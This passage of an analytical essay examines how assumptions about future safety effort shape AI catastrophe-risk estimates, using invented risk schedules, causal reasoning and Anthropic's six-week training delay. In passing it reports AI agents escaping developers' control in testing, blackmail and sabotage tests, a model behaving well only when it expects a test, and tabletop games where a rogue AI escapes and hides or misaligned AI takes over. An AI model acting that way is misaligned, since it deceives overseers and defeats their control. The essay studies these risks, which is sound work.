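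California's lawsuit against OpenAI over the July attack also relies on older laws that are not specific to AI. Attorney General Rob Bonta sued on November 16 under the state's Unfair Competition Law and public nuisance rules. The California Attorney General's Office, in *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026), alleges that OpenAI knowingly developed and tested advanced models without adequate safeguards. According to the complaint, OpenAI told investigators about more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing, but had publicly disclosed only 27. The court has not yet ruled on these allegations. The suit seeks an order to stop the alleged practices, so it could change how OpenAI tests its models even without new legislation.

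| Government | In force in December 2026 | Enforcement so far | Scheduled |
|---|---|---|---|
| European Union | Duties for general-purpose models, with fines and powers to inspect | Formal requests for information | Rules for high-risk uses of AI, in December 2027 and August 2028 |
| California | Safety frameworks, model reports and incident reports | A lawsuit against OpenAI under general laws | – |
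| New York | No duties yet | None | RAISE Act duties and penalties, from January 1, 2027 |
| US federal government | Voluntary access before release, and export controls | Temporary withdrawal of two Anthropic models | – |

### Freezes dated 2019, 2022 and 2026

Much of what now counts as ordinary practice would have been additional effort a few years ago:

| Part of safety effort | 2019 | 2022 | December 2026 |
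|---|---|---|---|
| People in the field | No reliable count | About 400 | More than 1,000 |
| Safety training of language models | Early experiments with human feedback | RLHF, mostly for following instructions and chat | RLHF plus training on principles, reasons and the use of tools |
| Company rules for catastrophic risk | No published frameworks | No published frameworks | Published frameworks, which California requires |
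| Laws written for the most powerful models | None | None in force | In force in the European Union and California |

The field's size in 2019 is uncertain partly because the 2025 count used each organization's 2025 size for every year it had existed. This exaggerates the field's size in earlier years and makes its growth look slower.

Experiments by Kutasov and colleagues suggest that Anthropic's chat-based safety training offered less protection once models could use tools, even though the training itself had not become worse. The experiments measured bad behavior in fictional tests, not the probability of catastrophe, but other safety methods could also become less effective as AI develops.

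Some estimates assume a level of effort that the world has already exceeded. In 2023 Karnofsky imagined a scenario in which the fields focused on existential risk from misaligned AI hardly grow. The wider AI safety field nearly tripled between 2022 and 2025, so the scenario no longer describes the world's path, though it could still describe growth from now on.

Safety effort can also disappear. In 2023 OpenAI promised a fifth of the computing power it had secured to a team studying how to control superintelligence, but it disbanded the team in 2024. Kokotajlo, who had left OpenAI by then, told Fortune (2024) that people there who focused on AGI safety were "being increasingly marginalized." He also pointed to the removal of three safety-focused board members in November 2023. President Biden's 2023 executive order required companies to report their largest training runs and safety test results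 to the government, until President Trump revoked it in January 2025. The EU has postponed its rules for high-risk uses of AI but not repealed them. A freeze dated late 2023 would therefore include some effort that a freeze dated December 2026 lacks.

### Does "naive safety effort" still describe companies?

Cotra assumed in 2022 that companies would work hard on their models' everyday behavior but take only basic measures against AI takeover. Companies still work hard on everyday behavior, but Anthropic now goes beyond basic measures against takeover. It looks for blackmail and sabotage during training, studies why its models misbehave, and has rules for catastrophic risk. Cotra's assumption about takeover measures fits xAI better, if Olson's count of two or three safety staff there is right.

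Cotra also assumed that a company whose model misbehaved would penalize the behavior and carry on. Anthropic did something similar when it trained Sonnet 4.5 on imitations of the blackmail test. It then found that this had fixed the symptom more than the cause, and changed its methods for later models. OpenAI responded to the July attack by changing the environment in which it tests models. Both companies did more than Cotra's fictional company does.

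The central problem she describes remains. Anthropic's newer methods still train a model partly by rewarding behavior that people or other AI systems judge to be good, and the company measures success largely by how the model behaves in tests. A model that behaved well only because it expected a test could score well too. Training on reasons and principles may make such a model less likely, but a low rate of misbehavior in tests doesn't rule out that possibility.

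Greater care about safety hasn't ended the race between companies. Mowshowitz reads Anthropic's filing as saying that the company won't slow the development of the most powerful AI on its own, and that it will lose to its rivals unless AI helps build better AI. A month later, though, Anthropic announced a delay of at least six weeks in training its next model. Its safety practice goes well beyond what Cotra assumed, but her scenario still fairly describes the competitive pressure it faces.

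### Why the trend depends on the measure

The number of people in AI safety rose from about 400 in 2022 to 1,100 in 2025, or roughly 40% a year. OpenAI grew much faster, from 375 employees in February 2023 (The Information) to about 4,500 in March 2026 (Fortune, 2026). OpenAI was about as large as the entire safety field at the start of this period and about four times as large by the end.

The same thing can happen inside a company. Fortune reported that OpenAI planned to reach about 8,000 employees by the end of 2026, with most of the new staff in product development, engineering, research and sales. If Olson's count of 200 safety staff is right, they made up about 4.4% of the company in March. If OpenAI meets its target and increases its safety staff to 300, their number will have grown by half, but their share of the company will have fallen to 3.75%. To keep the share constant, OpenAI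 would need about 356 safety staff.

Spending shows a similar pattern. Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies* reports that Anthropic's spending on computing is quadrupling each year. If spending on AI development quadruples in a year while safety spending grows by 35–50%, safety spending falls by more than 60% relative to development spending. The recent surge in philanthropy makes this fall smaller. The funders' projections for 2026, combined with EA Crux Project's growth rates for everyone else, put total safety spending at about 2.2 times its 2025 level. It would still fall by almost half relative to development spending if the latter quadrupled.

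This comparison is crude because it sets the whole safety field against the growth of one company's computing bill, which also pays for serving customers and some safety research. But safety's share would hold steady only if spending on AI development grew about as fast as safety spending.

*How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* estimates how the share of safety research has changed at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. A language model reads the titles of their papers and blog posts and estimates the probability that each is about safety. The method gives a short post as much weight as a year-long project. A company that began to keep its capabilities research secret but still published its safety work would appear to be devoting more of its effort to safety.

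Whether total safety effort or its share matters more depends on the kind of work. Researchers would need to find a way to detect deception only once if it worked on every model, however many models companies build. But the amount of monitoring needed grows with the number of AI systems in use. Growth in total effort should therefore reassure a forecaster who expects general solutions more than one who expects to rely on constant monitoring.

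Philanthropic funding is on course to more than triple between 2025 and 2026. If it kept growing at that rate, it would reach about $200 billion a year by 2030. That is at least twice the $37–100 billion a year that Ransohoff thinks philanthropists could spend on a broad range of causes, so a trend baseline can't extend 2026's growth rate for long.

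## How much does the baseline change the estimated risk?

A forecaster who can't say how fast safety effort will grow can still estimate how dangerous AI would be at several levels of effort. Together, these estimates form a risk schedule. The schedule below and the two forecasters, Nina and Omar, are invented. Both accept the schedule and differ only in how likely they think each level of effort is.

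| Safety effort | Risk of catastrophe | Nina's probability for this level | Omar's probability for this level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 50% | 0% | 0% |
| Frozen at today's level | 30% | 20% | 70% |
| Continues its recent trend | 20% | 60% | 30% |
| Increases greatly | 10% | 20% | 0% |

The baseline alone can move the answer from 10% to 50%, a factor of five, without any change of opinion about AI. To get an all-things-considered estimate, a forecaster multiplies the risk at each level by the probability of that level and adds up the results:

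P(catastrophe) = Σ P(level) × P(catastrophe | level)

Σ means "add these up for every level". Nina's estimate is 0 × 50% + 0.2 × 30% + 0.6 × 20% + 0.2 × 10% = 20%. Omar's is 0.7 × 30% + 0.3 × 20% = 27%.

Nina and Omar agree about AI, and their risk estimates differ because they disagree about politics. A government budget might narrow the difference, but an experiment on whether models deceive their users would not. If both became certain that safety effort would stay frozen, and learned nothing else, both would estimate the risk at 30%.

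Matching estimates can hide a larger disagreement. Suppose a third forecaster, Petra, thinks AI is much more dangerous than Nina does, except when people work very hard on safety. Her schedule is 80%, 60%, 30% and 4%. She expects a strong response, so she gives the four levels probabilities of 0, 0.1, 0.4 and 0.5. Her total is 6% + 12% + 2% = 20%, the same as Nina's. Someone who saw only the three totals would think Omar had the unusual views about AI.

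None of the three totals depends on the risk under zero effort, because all three forecasters give that level no chance of happening. Nina could raise her estimate of that risk from 50% to 95% and still report 20% overall. Readers can therefore infer almost nothing from an all-things-considered estimate about how dangerous AI would be if nobody tried to make it safe, and a low one is not good evidence that the danger was never serious.

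The formula works only if the levels cover every possibility without overlapping. A schedule can't use the six baselines as its rows, because existing rules could stay in force while safety research tripled, and the same world would then count twice. Nina's schedule has no row for a decline in effort, so she is assuming that effort won't decline. The dissolved teams and revoked orders of recent years make that assumption questionable.

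### Learning that effort stalled versus making it stall

Nina and Omar would both say 30% only if learning that safety effort had stalled gave them no evidence about AI itself. It might give them a lot, since people tend to work harder on a problem that looks dangerous.

Suppose that making AI safe is either hard or easy, with equal probability, and nobody knows which. Evidence of difficulty alarms people, so they are more likely to add safety effort if the problem is hard. These numbers are invented too:

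| | Hard problem | Easy problem |
|---|---|---|
| Probability | 50% | 50% |
| Risk if people add no effort | 60% | 10% |
| Chance that people add effort | 90% | 30% |

Suppose there are 200 possible worlds, 100 with a hard problem and 100 with an easy one. People add no effort in 10 of the hard worlds and 70 of the easy ones. Catastrophe follows in 6 of those 10 and 7 of those 70, or 13 of 80 worlds in total, so the risk is about 16% for someone who learns that people added no effort. This news is bad because the effort is missing, but also reassuring because it suggests the problem was easy.

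Now suppose that something prevents added effort in all 200 worlds. Catastrophe follows in 60 of the hard worlds and 10 of the easy ones, which is 70 out of 200, or 35%. The missing effort is no longer evidence about difficulty, because it is missing in hard and easy worlds alike.

In symbols, learning that people added no effort lowers the probability of a hard problem from 50% to 12.5%:

P(hard | no added effort) = (0.5 × 0.1) / (0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.7) = 0.125

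P(catastrophe | no added effort) = 0.125 × 0.6 + 0.875 × 0.1 ≈ 0.16

Imposing the absence of effort leaves the probability of a hard problem at 50%:

P(catastrophe | do(no added effort)) = 0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.35

The computer scientist Judea Pearl developed the theory behind this distinction. *On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference*, by Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues, credits him with a framework that separates seeing, doing and imagining. The 16% estimate is about seeing, and the 35% estimate is about doing. Imagining covers what would have happened if the past had been different, such as how dangerous AI would be today if nobody had done any safety work since 2019.

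The 35% is the right figure for a baseline, because someone who asks about the risk "without additional safety effort" usually wants to know what that effort protects against. The 16% is low partly because it comes mostly from scenarios where little protection was needed.

Suppose that, in this example, added effort halves the risk, to 30% if the problem is hard and 5% if it is easy. Catastrophe then follows in an average of 27 of the 90 hard worlds where people add effort and 1.5 of the 30 easy ones, or about 24% of the 120. In worlds where people didn't add effort, the figure is only 16%, even though effort halves the risk in every world. This happens because people add effort mostly in worlds where the problem is hard.

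*The Formal Notation of Causality* warns against this error in general terms. If Y is more likely when X is present, X may cause Y, or some third factor may affect both. In the example, the third factor is the difficulty of the problem. Comparing only worlds where the problem is equally hard would reveal the effort's true effect. A real forecaster has to work out which factors to hold fixed, and there may be many, including how well governments get along and how competent the leading companies are.

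The weighted-average formula must use the risk given that each level of effort is observed, not the risk if that level were imposed. In the example, people add effort in 60% of worlds, so the overall risk is 0.6 × 23.75% + 0.4 × 16.25% = 20.75%. Using the imposed risks, 17.5% with added effort and 35% without, would incorrectly give 24.5%. Nina can use one schedule for both her baselines and her overall estimate only if she thinks nothing affects both the level of effort and the danger.

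If an extreme baseline such as zero effort has no chance of happening, P(catastrophe | zero effort) is undefined. The imposed risk, P(catastrophe | do(zero effort)), can still be defined, provided the forecaster has some idea of how effort affects risk and the imagined world is coherent.

### Which way does the error run?

In the example, the risk is lower when we observe that nobody added effort than when we impose that condition, because people add more effort when the danger is greater. Ord expected something like this when he predicted that near misses would alarm people. Other causes work in the opposite direction. For example, fierce competition between companies could make AI more dangerous and also leave less time for safety work. If people added effort in only 30% of hard worlds and 90% of easy ones, the worlds without added effort would be mostly hard. The risk in them would be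 about 54%, compared with 35% if no effort were added in any world. Both mechanisms probably operate, and nobody has measured which is stronger.

The AI Futures Project has run about a hundred tabletop exercises in which people play governments, companies and AI systems. These exercises illustrate both seeing and doing. Kokotajlo told 80,000 Hours that most of the games start a few months before AI automates AI research and let the players do whatever they think is realistic. In three or four of them, players reached an international agreement to shut down AI progress and rebuild it slowly, each time because a rogue AI had escaped and was hiding on computers around the world. Someone comparing these games with the rest would find agreements and escaped AI systems together, and might conclude that agreements are a bad sign.

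In about ten other games, the organizers stipulated at the start that the United States and China had informally agreed to attempt something like Plan A. This is much closer to imposing a level of effort, because no disaster had to happen first. Kokotajlo said these games went much better on average, though some still failed. In roughly two of them, players restricted computing power for years without learning much about alignment, then a new American administration removed the limits and misaligned AI took over. In another, researchers solved alignment but the American president became a dictator.

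The games are weak evidence about the size of the risk. Few included a stipulated deal, and the person playing the AI systems often decides whether those systems are misaligned, so the results partly reflect what the players already believed. But the games do show how to study the effect of a treaty. A forecaster can assume the treaty from the start instead of waiting to see which scenarios lead to one.

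Kokotajlo's 15% risk of catastrophe under Plan A could mean the risk in worlds where governments adopt the plan on their own, or the risk if today's governments were somehow bound by it. Governments that adopted it on their own would probably be unusually capable, or else badly frightened by something that had already gone wrong, so the first risk could be lower or higher than the second.

Survey respondents may treat extra safety research as evidence about the kind of society that would fund it, even when the question tries to prevent this. The notes in Bensinger's 2021 survey, *"Existential risk from AI" survey results*, placed the imagined research effort in an "otherwise maximally similar" world, so respondents were meant to add the research and change as little else as possible. One respondent, who answered 20% to both questions, nevertheless remarked that a world with so much technical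 research would probably also put far more work into governance and ethics, and called this a "confounder", meaning a third factor that affects both things being compared. The respondent who thought that a civilization willing to wait for so much research would already be much safer made a similar inference. If they had included the extra governance work in their estimates, they would have attributed to technical research some safety that came from elsewhere.

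### Estimates that come in pairs

Few people have given risk figures for two baselines, and for most of them the two figures differ by less than the fivefold range in Nina's schedule. Ord's figures for all existential risks differ by a factor of about two, as do Shah's for misaligned AI.

One forum commenter, replying to someone who found it hard to see how anybody could put the chance of doom as low as 10 or 20%, gave an estimate with a wider gap. The commenter expected doom to prevail if people make only small efforts to avoid it, but put the chance at about 20–30% because they expected substantial efforts. If "prevail" means a probability above 50%, the expected effort lowers the risk by at least 20 percentage points. The commenter could therefore agree with a pessimist who says "doom is likely by default" about how dangerous AI is with little effort.

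The commenter gave four reasons for hope, two about the problem itself and two about the response. Researchers might find a fairly simple description of something like kindness that works as a goal for AI, and different minds might tend to converge on enough of morality. AI might also help people coordinate, possibly after a harmful incident serves as a warning, and people might use AI to expand alignment work massively.

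The other participant thought there was about a 20% chance that humanity would coordinate to hold off from building dangerous AI for several years, long enough to work out how to end the immediate danger. About two-thirds of their hope came from this. They agreed that AI was already helping coordination to some extent, but doubted that it would help enough, and said they would be much more optimistic if they expected advanced AI to take longer. They expected a weaker response, as Omar did, but unlike Omar they also seemed to disagree about AI, since they thought morality was only about 5% likely to converge in a useful way.

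The comment also contains a second baseline. The commenter expected researchers, "by default", to solve enough of the alignment problem to prevent takeover by a single system, and thought that most of the risk came from large numbers of interacting AI systems and an economy that no longer depends on people. "By default" here seems to mean "on the course I expect". It can hardly mean "with only small efforts", because the commenter expected doom in that case.

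In a separate forum exchange about alignment research, one participant guessed that doing a huge amount of fairly ordinary research very well and at the right time would cut the risk of takeover from 50% to 5%. Another objected that a 90% reduction couldn't be right, because the methods' successes are correlated. Suppose each of three methods has a 50% chance of preventing a takeover that would otherwise happen. If the methods fail independently, all three fail only one time in eight, so the risk falls from 50% to about 6%. If they all fail in the same cases, for example because a sufficiently clever system can defeat any of them, the risk falls only to 25%. Anyone who fills in the bottom row of a risk schedule has to assume something about how correlated these failures are.

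Comparing such pairs by the ratio of their risks can be misleading near 100%, where a small relative change in the chance of doom can be a large one in the chance of survival. Critch's estimate was over 90% assuming no major regulatory effort and 80% without that assumption, so the chance of doom fell only slightly while the chance of survival at least doubled. Odds treat both ends of the scale alike. The odds of an event are its probability divided by the probability that it doesn't happen, so 80% is odds of 4 to 1 and 90% is 9 to 1.

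| Source of the pair | Less effort | More effort | Ratio of risks | Ratio of odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ord, all existential risks | 33% | 17% | 2.0 | 2.5 |
| Shah, misaligned AI | 10% | 5% | 2.0 | 2.1 |
| Critch | Over 90% | 80% | At least 1.1 | At least 2.25 |
| Gleave, none against median effort | 65% | 35% | 1.9 | 3.4 |
| Clarke's survey, medians | 25% | 10% | 2.5 | 3.0 |
| Forum guess about alignment research | 50% | 5% | 10 | 19 |

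Gleave's figures are the midpoints of his ranges. Apart from the forum guess, the odds fall by a factor of between two and about three and a half, even though the risks run from 5% to over 90%. The similar ratios could easily be a coincidence, and they aren't a reliable rule for converting one baseline into another, because the pairs compare different amounts of effort and concern different outcomes. Shah and Clarke's respondents estimated the risk without one community's work, Critch without a major international effort, and Gleave without the efforts of the whole safety field.

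There are also too few pairs of estimates to support a rule. The main examples outside the table are the two scenarios that Saeri and colleagues put to their experts and Kokotajlo's estimates with and without Plan A. People who give two figures may also be unusually interested in what effort can achieve, which could make the typical gap look too large. Complete schedules are rarer still. Gleave's covers three levels of effort. A participant in a forum debate about slowing AI said that the curve relating the chance of successful alignment to the number of years the leading developers are willing to give up is what matters, and that their group was trying to survey respected thinkers about it. Such a survey would give many people's risk schedules for one kind of effort, which no published survey of AI risk has yet done.

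## How does the baseline change the value of further work?

The value of more safety work depends on how far it would lower the risk, though people often argue for or against it by citing an estimate of the risk itself. In Nina's schedule, the risk is 50% with no safety effort, 30% with frozen effort, 20% if effort follows its recent trend and 10% if it increases greatly. "The value of safety work" could then mean at least three things.

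Safety effort as a whole lowers the risk from 50% to 20%, or by 30 percentage points. The growth in effort that Nina expects, compared with a freeze at today's level, lowers it from 30% to 20%, or by 10 points. The marginal value of one more project is how much it lowers the risk when added to the effort that would have happened anyway. Suppose a project raises the chance of a large increase in effort from 20% to 21% and lowers the chance that effort follows its trend from 60% to 59%. The risk is 10 points lower with the large increase than with the trend, so Nina's overall estimate falls by 1% of 10 points, or 0.1 point, from 20% to 19.9%. If half of the project replaces work that others would have done, her estimate falls by only 0.05 point.

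A tenth of a point is a one-in-a-thousand chance of preventing a catastrophe, which would be a remarkable achievement for a single project, though it is only one three-hundredth of the 30 points that safety effort achieves as a whole. The project's value doesn't depend on how dangerous AI would be if nobody did anything. If Nina raised her estimate of the risk with no effort from 50% to 95%, the total value of safety effort would rise to 75 points, but the project would still be worth 0.1 point.

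Donors can make the same mistake with money. Suppose effort on the recent trend costs $10 billion and a large increase would bring the total to $40 billion. The first $10 billion removes 30 points of risk, or 3 points per billion. The next $30 billion removes 10 points, or a third of a point per billion. A donor who judged the next billion by the average of the first $10 billion would overestimate its value ninefold.

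### Steep and flat schedules

A high risk doesn't mean further work is worth a lot. The table applies the same project to Nina's schedule, Petra's schedule and the schedule of Quentin, a new forecaster who is far more pessimistic.

| Forecaster | Frozen effort | Recent trend | Large increase | Value of the project |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nina | 30% | 20% | 10% | 0.1 point |
| Petra | 60% | 30% | 4% | 0.26 point |
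| Quentin | 90% | 88% | 86% | 0.02 point |

Quentin's estimate of the risk from AI on the recent trend is more than four times Nina's, yet he should value the project only a fifth as much. Nina and Petra have the same overall estimate, 20%, but the project is worth 2.6 times as much to Petra because she thinks a large increase in effort would remove nearly all of the risk.

Some people who think the problem is very hard have schedules like Quentin's for modest amounts of effort. *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) gives the AI Futures Project's view that making the risk very small would take many years of slower development. America's lead over China is much shorter than that, so the group thinks an international agreement is probably necessary. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, compares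 AI development to driving at 90 km/h in thick fog somewhere near the Grand Canyon, where slowing to 50 km/h isn't enough because the driver needs to stop.

Novelty is one reason ordinary care might achieve little. In the dialogue that opens *Security Mindset and the Logistic Success Curve*, an expert explains that someone building a simple internet-connected system can look up how others guard against attackers, but has to invent the precautions if the system is very novel. Superintelligence would be about as novel as a system can be, so a company could follow every established practice and still be far from safe.

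Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, expects modest restraint to help much more. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) quotes an essay in which he argued that even an extra year or two before critical capabilities arrive could greatly reduce the risk. Lifland doubts that researchers are only a year or two from knowing with high confidence how to align superintelligence, even with AI speeding up their work. The two therefore disagree about how much the first couple of years of delay would reduce the risk.

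Uncertainty about how hard the problem is can make modest effort worthwhile, even if success requires a minimum amount of work. Suppose AI becomes safe only after some number of extra years of research, and any whole number from 1 to 20 is equally likely. One extra year then lowers the risk by 5 percentage points, although there is a 95% chance that it isn't enough. A forecaster certain that the work would take at least ten years would give the first year no value by itself.

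### Is work worth most when the risk is near even?

A student who is almost certain to pass an exam gains little from another hour of study, and so does one who is almost certain to fail. The hour matters most to a student on the borderline. One can argue that safety work is similar, and that it is worth most when catastrophe is about as likely as not. This follows if a given amount of work divides the odds of catastrophe by the same number whatever the starting risk. The table shows what happens if it halves them:

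| Risk before | Risk after | Fall in risk |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 98% | 1 point |
| 90% | 82% | 8 points |
| 50% | 33% | 17 points |
| 10% | 5.3% | 4.7 points |
| 1% | 0.5% | 0.5 point |

These numbers come from an S-shaped curve called a logistic curve. It is nearly flat close to 100%, so it also supports the pessimists' claim that modest effort barely helps when the problem is very hard. Two people who agree about the curve could still disagree by a factor of 17 about the value of the same work if one puts the risk at 99% and the other at 50%.

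Not all work affects the odds in this way. Work that removes a fixed share of the risk is worth most when the risk is highest. Halving a 90% risk lowers it by 45 percentage points, while halving a 10% risk lowers it by only 5. Shah made this kind of assumption when he supposed that longtermists' action would halve the risk.

A third possibility is that safety work lowers the danger in each month that powerful AI is under development. The economist Li Gan models this in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026). In the model, an AI company divides its computing power among research on more capable models, safety research and customers. Over 18 months, its AI goes from automating programming to outperforming top experts, and the company risks losing control of it throughout. Safety knowledge reduces the danger in all later months, so earlier research protects more.

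Gan calculates the effect of moving some computing power from customers to safety research, mostly near the start. This lowers the risk by 24 percentage points (from 75% to 51%) if the default risk is high, but by only 11 (from 25% to 14%) if it is low. The benefit of the same policy therefore depends on a judgment about the default risk, which the model takes as given. Gan presents these figures as a conditional scenario, not an estimate of the actual risk.

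The monthly dangers add up to a cumulative hazard, H, and the probability of catastrophe is

P(catastrophe) = 1 − e^(−H)

In both of Gan's cases, the policy roughly halves H. Under this formula, a small percentage cut in H removes the most risk when H is 1, a risk of about 63%. Work is therefore most valuable when the risk is somewhat above 50%, and its value falls more slowly as the risk rises from there than the logistic curve implies. If the risk is 99%, halving H lowers it to 90%, while halving the odds lowers it only to 98%.

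The policy's apparent value also depends on how Gan holds safety effort fixed. In the baseline, safety research gets a constant 5% of the company's computing power, which doubles every six months, so the amount for safety doubles too. If the baseline fixed the amount instead of the share, the default risk would be higher and the same final allocation would seem to achieve more, because part of its benefit would come from growth that Gan's baseline already includes.

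### Shah on diminishing returns

Shah's estimates imply that a group's first efforts can achieve much more than its later ones. The action he expected from longtermists lowers his estimate from 10% to 5%, but a surprisingly large effort would lower it only to 3 or 4%. Aird was surprised that the extra effort would achieve so little, and asked whether the returns to more work already diminish steeply or whether Shah expected other people to join later and solve the easier problems.

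Shah's view was closer to the second. With many groups arguing for caution, he expected somebody to raise most of the relevant considerations whatever longtermists did. He also thought that much more effort by longtermists probably wouldn't lead to much more by everyone else. If longtermists supply 20 of every 100 hours of safety work, for example, doubling their contribution raises the total by only 20%. The extra hours would also achieve less per hour than earlier ones, because research has diminishing returns.

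He could imagine the risk falling to 1 in 1,000 if longtermists' actions were very successful, and he didn't think it had a minimum of 3 or 4%. He said all of these numbers were anchored on his initial 10%.

His main reason is a forecast about other people, so someone who accepts his views about AI could still reject his conclusion. If governments and companies lose interest, more of the easy work will remain for anyone who continues. Suppose the risk is 30% if effort is frozen, 20% if it follows the trend and 16% if it increases a lot. A project that shifts one percentage point of probability from frozen effort to the trend lowers the risk by 0.1 percentage points, while one that shifts the same amount from the trend to a large increase lowers it by only 0.04. Omar, who expects effort to stall, therefore has more reason than Nina to look for projects that keep existing work going.

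### How other people respond

Displacement is the part of added work that replaces work others would have done. Suppose two teams are looking for the same dangerous flaw, either would find it alone, and finding it cuts the risk by 10 points. Removing one team changes nothing, but removing both raises the risk by 10 points. An excluded-group baseline that left out only one team, whichever it was, would make that team's work look worthless.

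Displaced money can still do some good. If a new donor pays for a safety project that a foundation had planned to support, the foundation may spend its money on another safety project that is almost as useful. If the foundation gives the money to an opera house instead, the new donation increases total funding for opera but not for safety.

Crowding in, the opposite of displacement, happens when one group's work prompts others to do more. Amodei's case for Anthropic relies on this effect. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), he describes a "Race to the Top", in which rivals adopt Anthropic's published safety techniques and copy its responsible practices to compete for staff. When candidates accept a job at Anthropic because of such a practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down why. He reports that after a few have done so, other companies almost always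 become much more interested in the practice.

This is some evidence of crowding in, but it comes from the head of the company that gets the credit, and it doesn't show what rivals would have done otherwise. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, likes the practice but worries that candidates may name whatever helps them fit in at Anthropic. Rivals would then get a false impression of what attracts staff.

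People may also respond to greater safety by taking more risks, which economists call offsetting behavior. A driver with better brakes, for example, might drive faster. A group that improves safety may also speed up the development of dangerous AI. Amodei acknowledges that a leading company has more influence on others' safety practices but also accelerates the field. Mowshowitz argues that Anthropic's example encourages rivals to race to superintelligence as well as to copy its precautions. He thinks the harm outweighs the benefit because even Anthropic's precautions are inadequate.

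Amodei claims that a company run in this way could make the overall risk lower than if it didn't exist. This claim uses an excluded-group baseline for Anthropic, so the comparison has to include both the safety practices and the acceleration. The value of one more safety practice today is a separate question, since Anthropic already exists and much of the acceleration has already happened. The practice could be worth adopting even if founding the company was a mistake.

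Rivals' responses matter even more if a company considers stopping altogether. In July 2026, 1,386 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement that describes intense competitive pressure on companies and countries not to slow down alone. A commenter on *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) gives an example in which things have about an 80% chance of going well with Anthropic in the race, but only 60% if a less careful company takes its place. In that case, stopping alone raises the risk by 20 percentage points.

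A company could reduce this danger by making its pause conditional. Irving (2026), in *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, proposes that a company stop capabilities research, move the staff to alignment and products, and resume training if others don't follow. The company would then lose little if its pause didn't lead others to hold back. But Irving points out that the company would have to judge from ambiguous evidence whether its rivals were responding, which companies are not used to doing.

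Restraint could also spread without anyone's agreement. In *How to pace the US frontier*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) argue that slowing American companies would slow Chinese ones too, because the Chinese companies would have weaker American models to steal, or to distill by training their own models on the American models' answers.

These are arguments and anecdotes rather than measurements, but a forecaster can include guesses about them in the calculation. If d is the share of a project that displaces other work, c is the extra work it prompts and o is the share of the benefit that offsetting behavior cancels, with all three measured relative to the original project, then

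Net fall in risk = 0.1 point × (1 − d + c − o)

With d at 50%, c at 30% and o at 20%, the project is worth 0.06 point. If o is greater than 1 − d + c, the project makes the world more dangerous.

### Anthropic's six-week delay

In November 2026, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining, the first large stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Anthropic wanted time to improve the model's alignment and to protect its weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, from theft. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that no security incident prompted the delay and that the company would extend it if necessary. Amodei called six weeks very substantial in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

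*Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) describes the six weeks as a delay in releasing a model. Anthropic had separately paused general releases until it could improve its filters against misuse. Pausing releases keeps finished models from the public, while delaying pretraining makes the next model arrive later.

The AI Futures Project modeled the six-week pretraining delay and found that it postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only 2 to 3 days, or about 5 to 7% of the delay. Lifland thinks this estimate is slightly too low. Anthropic can keep improving its methods through research during the delay and train a better model when pretraining resumes.

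The 2 to 3 days are measured against a forecast of AI progress in which pretraining isn't delayed. *AI Takeoff* (ronbodkin, 2026) describes the group's forecasting model as assuming that computing power grows on a fixed path regardless of AI progress. The model's median date for AI that outperforms top experts is July 2027. If the group used the same settings here, its baseline is rapid AI development that the delay barely slows. This baseline concerns the speed of AI development, so it doesn't correspond to any of the six baselines for safety effort.

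Lifland offers the figure only as a measure of delay to capabilities, so it omits the two benefits Anthropic mainly wanted, better security and better alignment. It also omits any effect on rivals or legislators, and the possible harm if a less careful company gains ground.

The omitted benefits could easily be larger than the one in the model. Suppose that a year of delay would cut the risk by 10 points, spread evenly over the year. A delay of 2.5 days would then cut it by about 0.07 point. Now suppose that theft of the model's weights would raise the risk by 10 points, and that the extra security work lowers the chance of theft from 5% to 4%. That work alone would cut the risk by 0.1 point. If Anthropic would have made half of the security improvements by January anyway, the delay accounts for 0.05 point of that cut. All these inputs are guesses, and the estimate of 2 to 3 days can replace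 only the one for the length of the delay.

A commenter on StanislavKrym's post asked whether the delay was real, since Anthropic might have just finished pretraining some models and already planned to spend the next few weeks on later stages of training. If so, part of the six-week gap belongs in the baseline, and the announcement changes less than it seems to. Another commenter thought someone inside the company would probably expose a fake pause after such a public statement.

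Forecasters have modeled several stronger measures in the same way. Two are waiting periods, during which a company may not use a new model to research more capable ones. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait as an experiment, and Amodei suggests that the law require 60 to 90 days.

| Measure | Modeled delay | What arrives later | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six-week delay in pretraining one model | 2–3 days | Dangerous capabilities | Lifland |
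| 14-day wait for every new model | About 4 weeks | AI that can do nearly all white-collar work | Lifland |
| 14-day wait for every new model | 37 days | Superintelligence | Gould and Bostock |
| 60-day wait for every new model | 126 days | Superintelligence | Gould and Bostock |
| 15% cap on computing power for capabilities research, from January 2027 | About a year | Very rapid AI progress driven by AI research | Larsen and Dean |

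A waiting period has a larger effect than a single pretraining delay because it applies to each new model. But as Gould and Bostock explain, companies can continue their research with the previous model, which is only slightly worse. Even the 60-day wait therefore provides much less than the extra year or two that Amodei wanted.

The cap would provide about a year, but Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, think this is most likely not enough to prevent AI takeover. They would use the year to put a more durable policy in place, such as the international agreement in Plan A, so the year's value depends largely on how much it raises the chance of such an agreement. Anthropic's delay could help in the same way if it makes other companies or governments more willing to accept limits, even though it would postpone dangerous capabilities by only 2 to 3 days.

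## What happens when an economic model starts from zero spending?

A risk schedule can also take the form of a formula, which gives the risk at every level of effort instead of three or four. Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?*, used one to estimate how much of its income society should spend on preventing AI from causing human extinction. Charles Jones is an economist at Stanford, and his schedule begins at zero spending:

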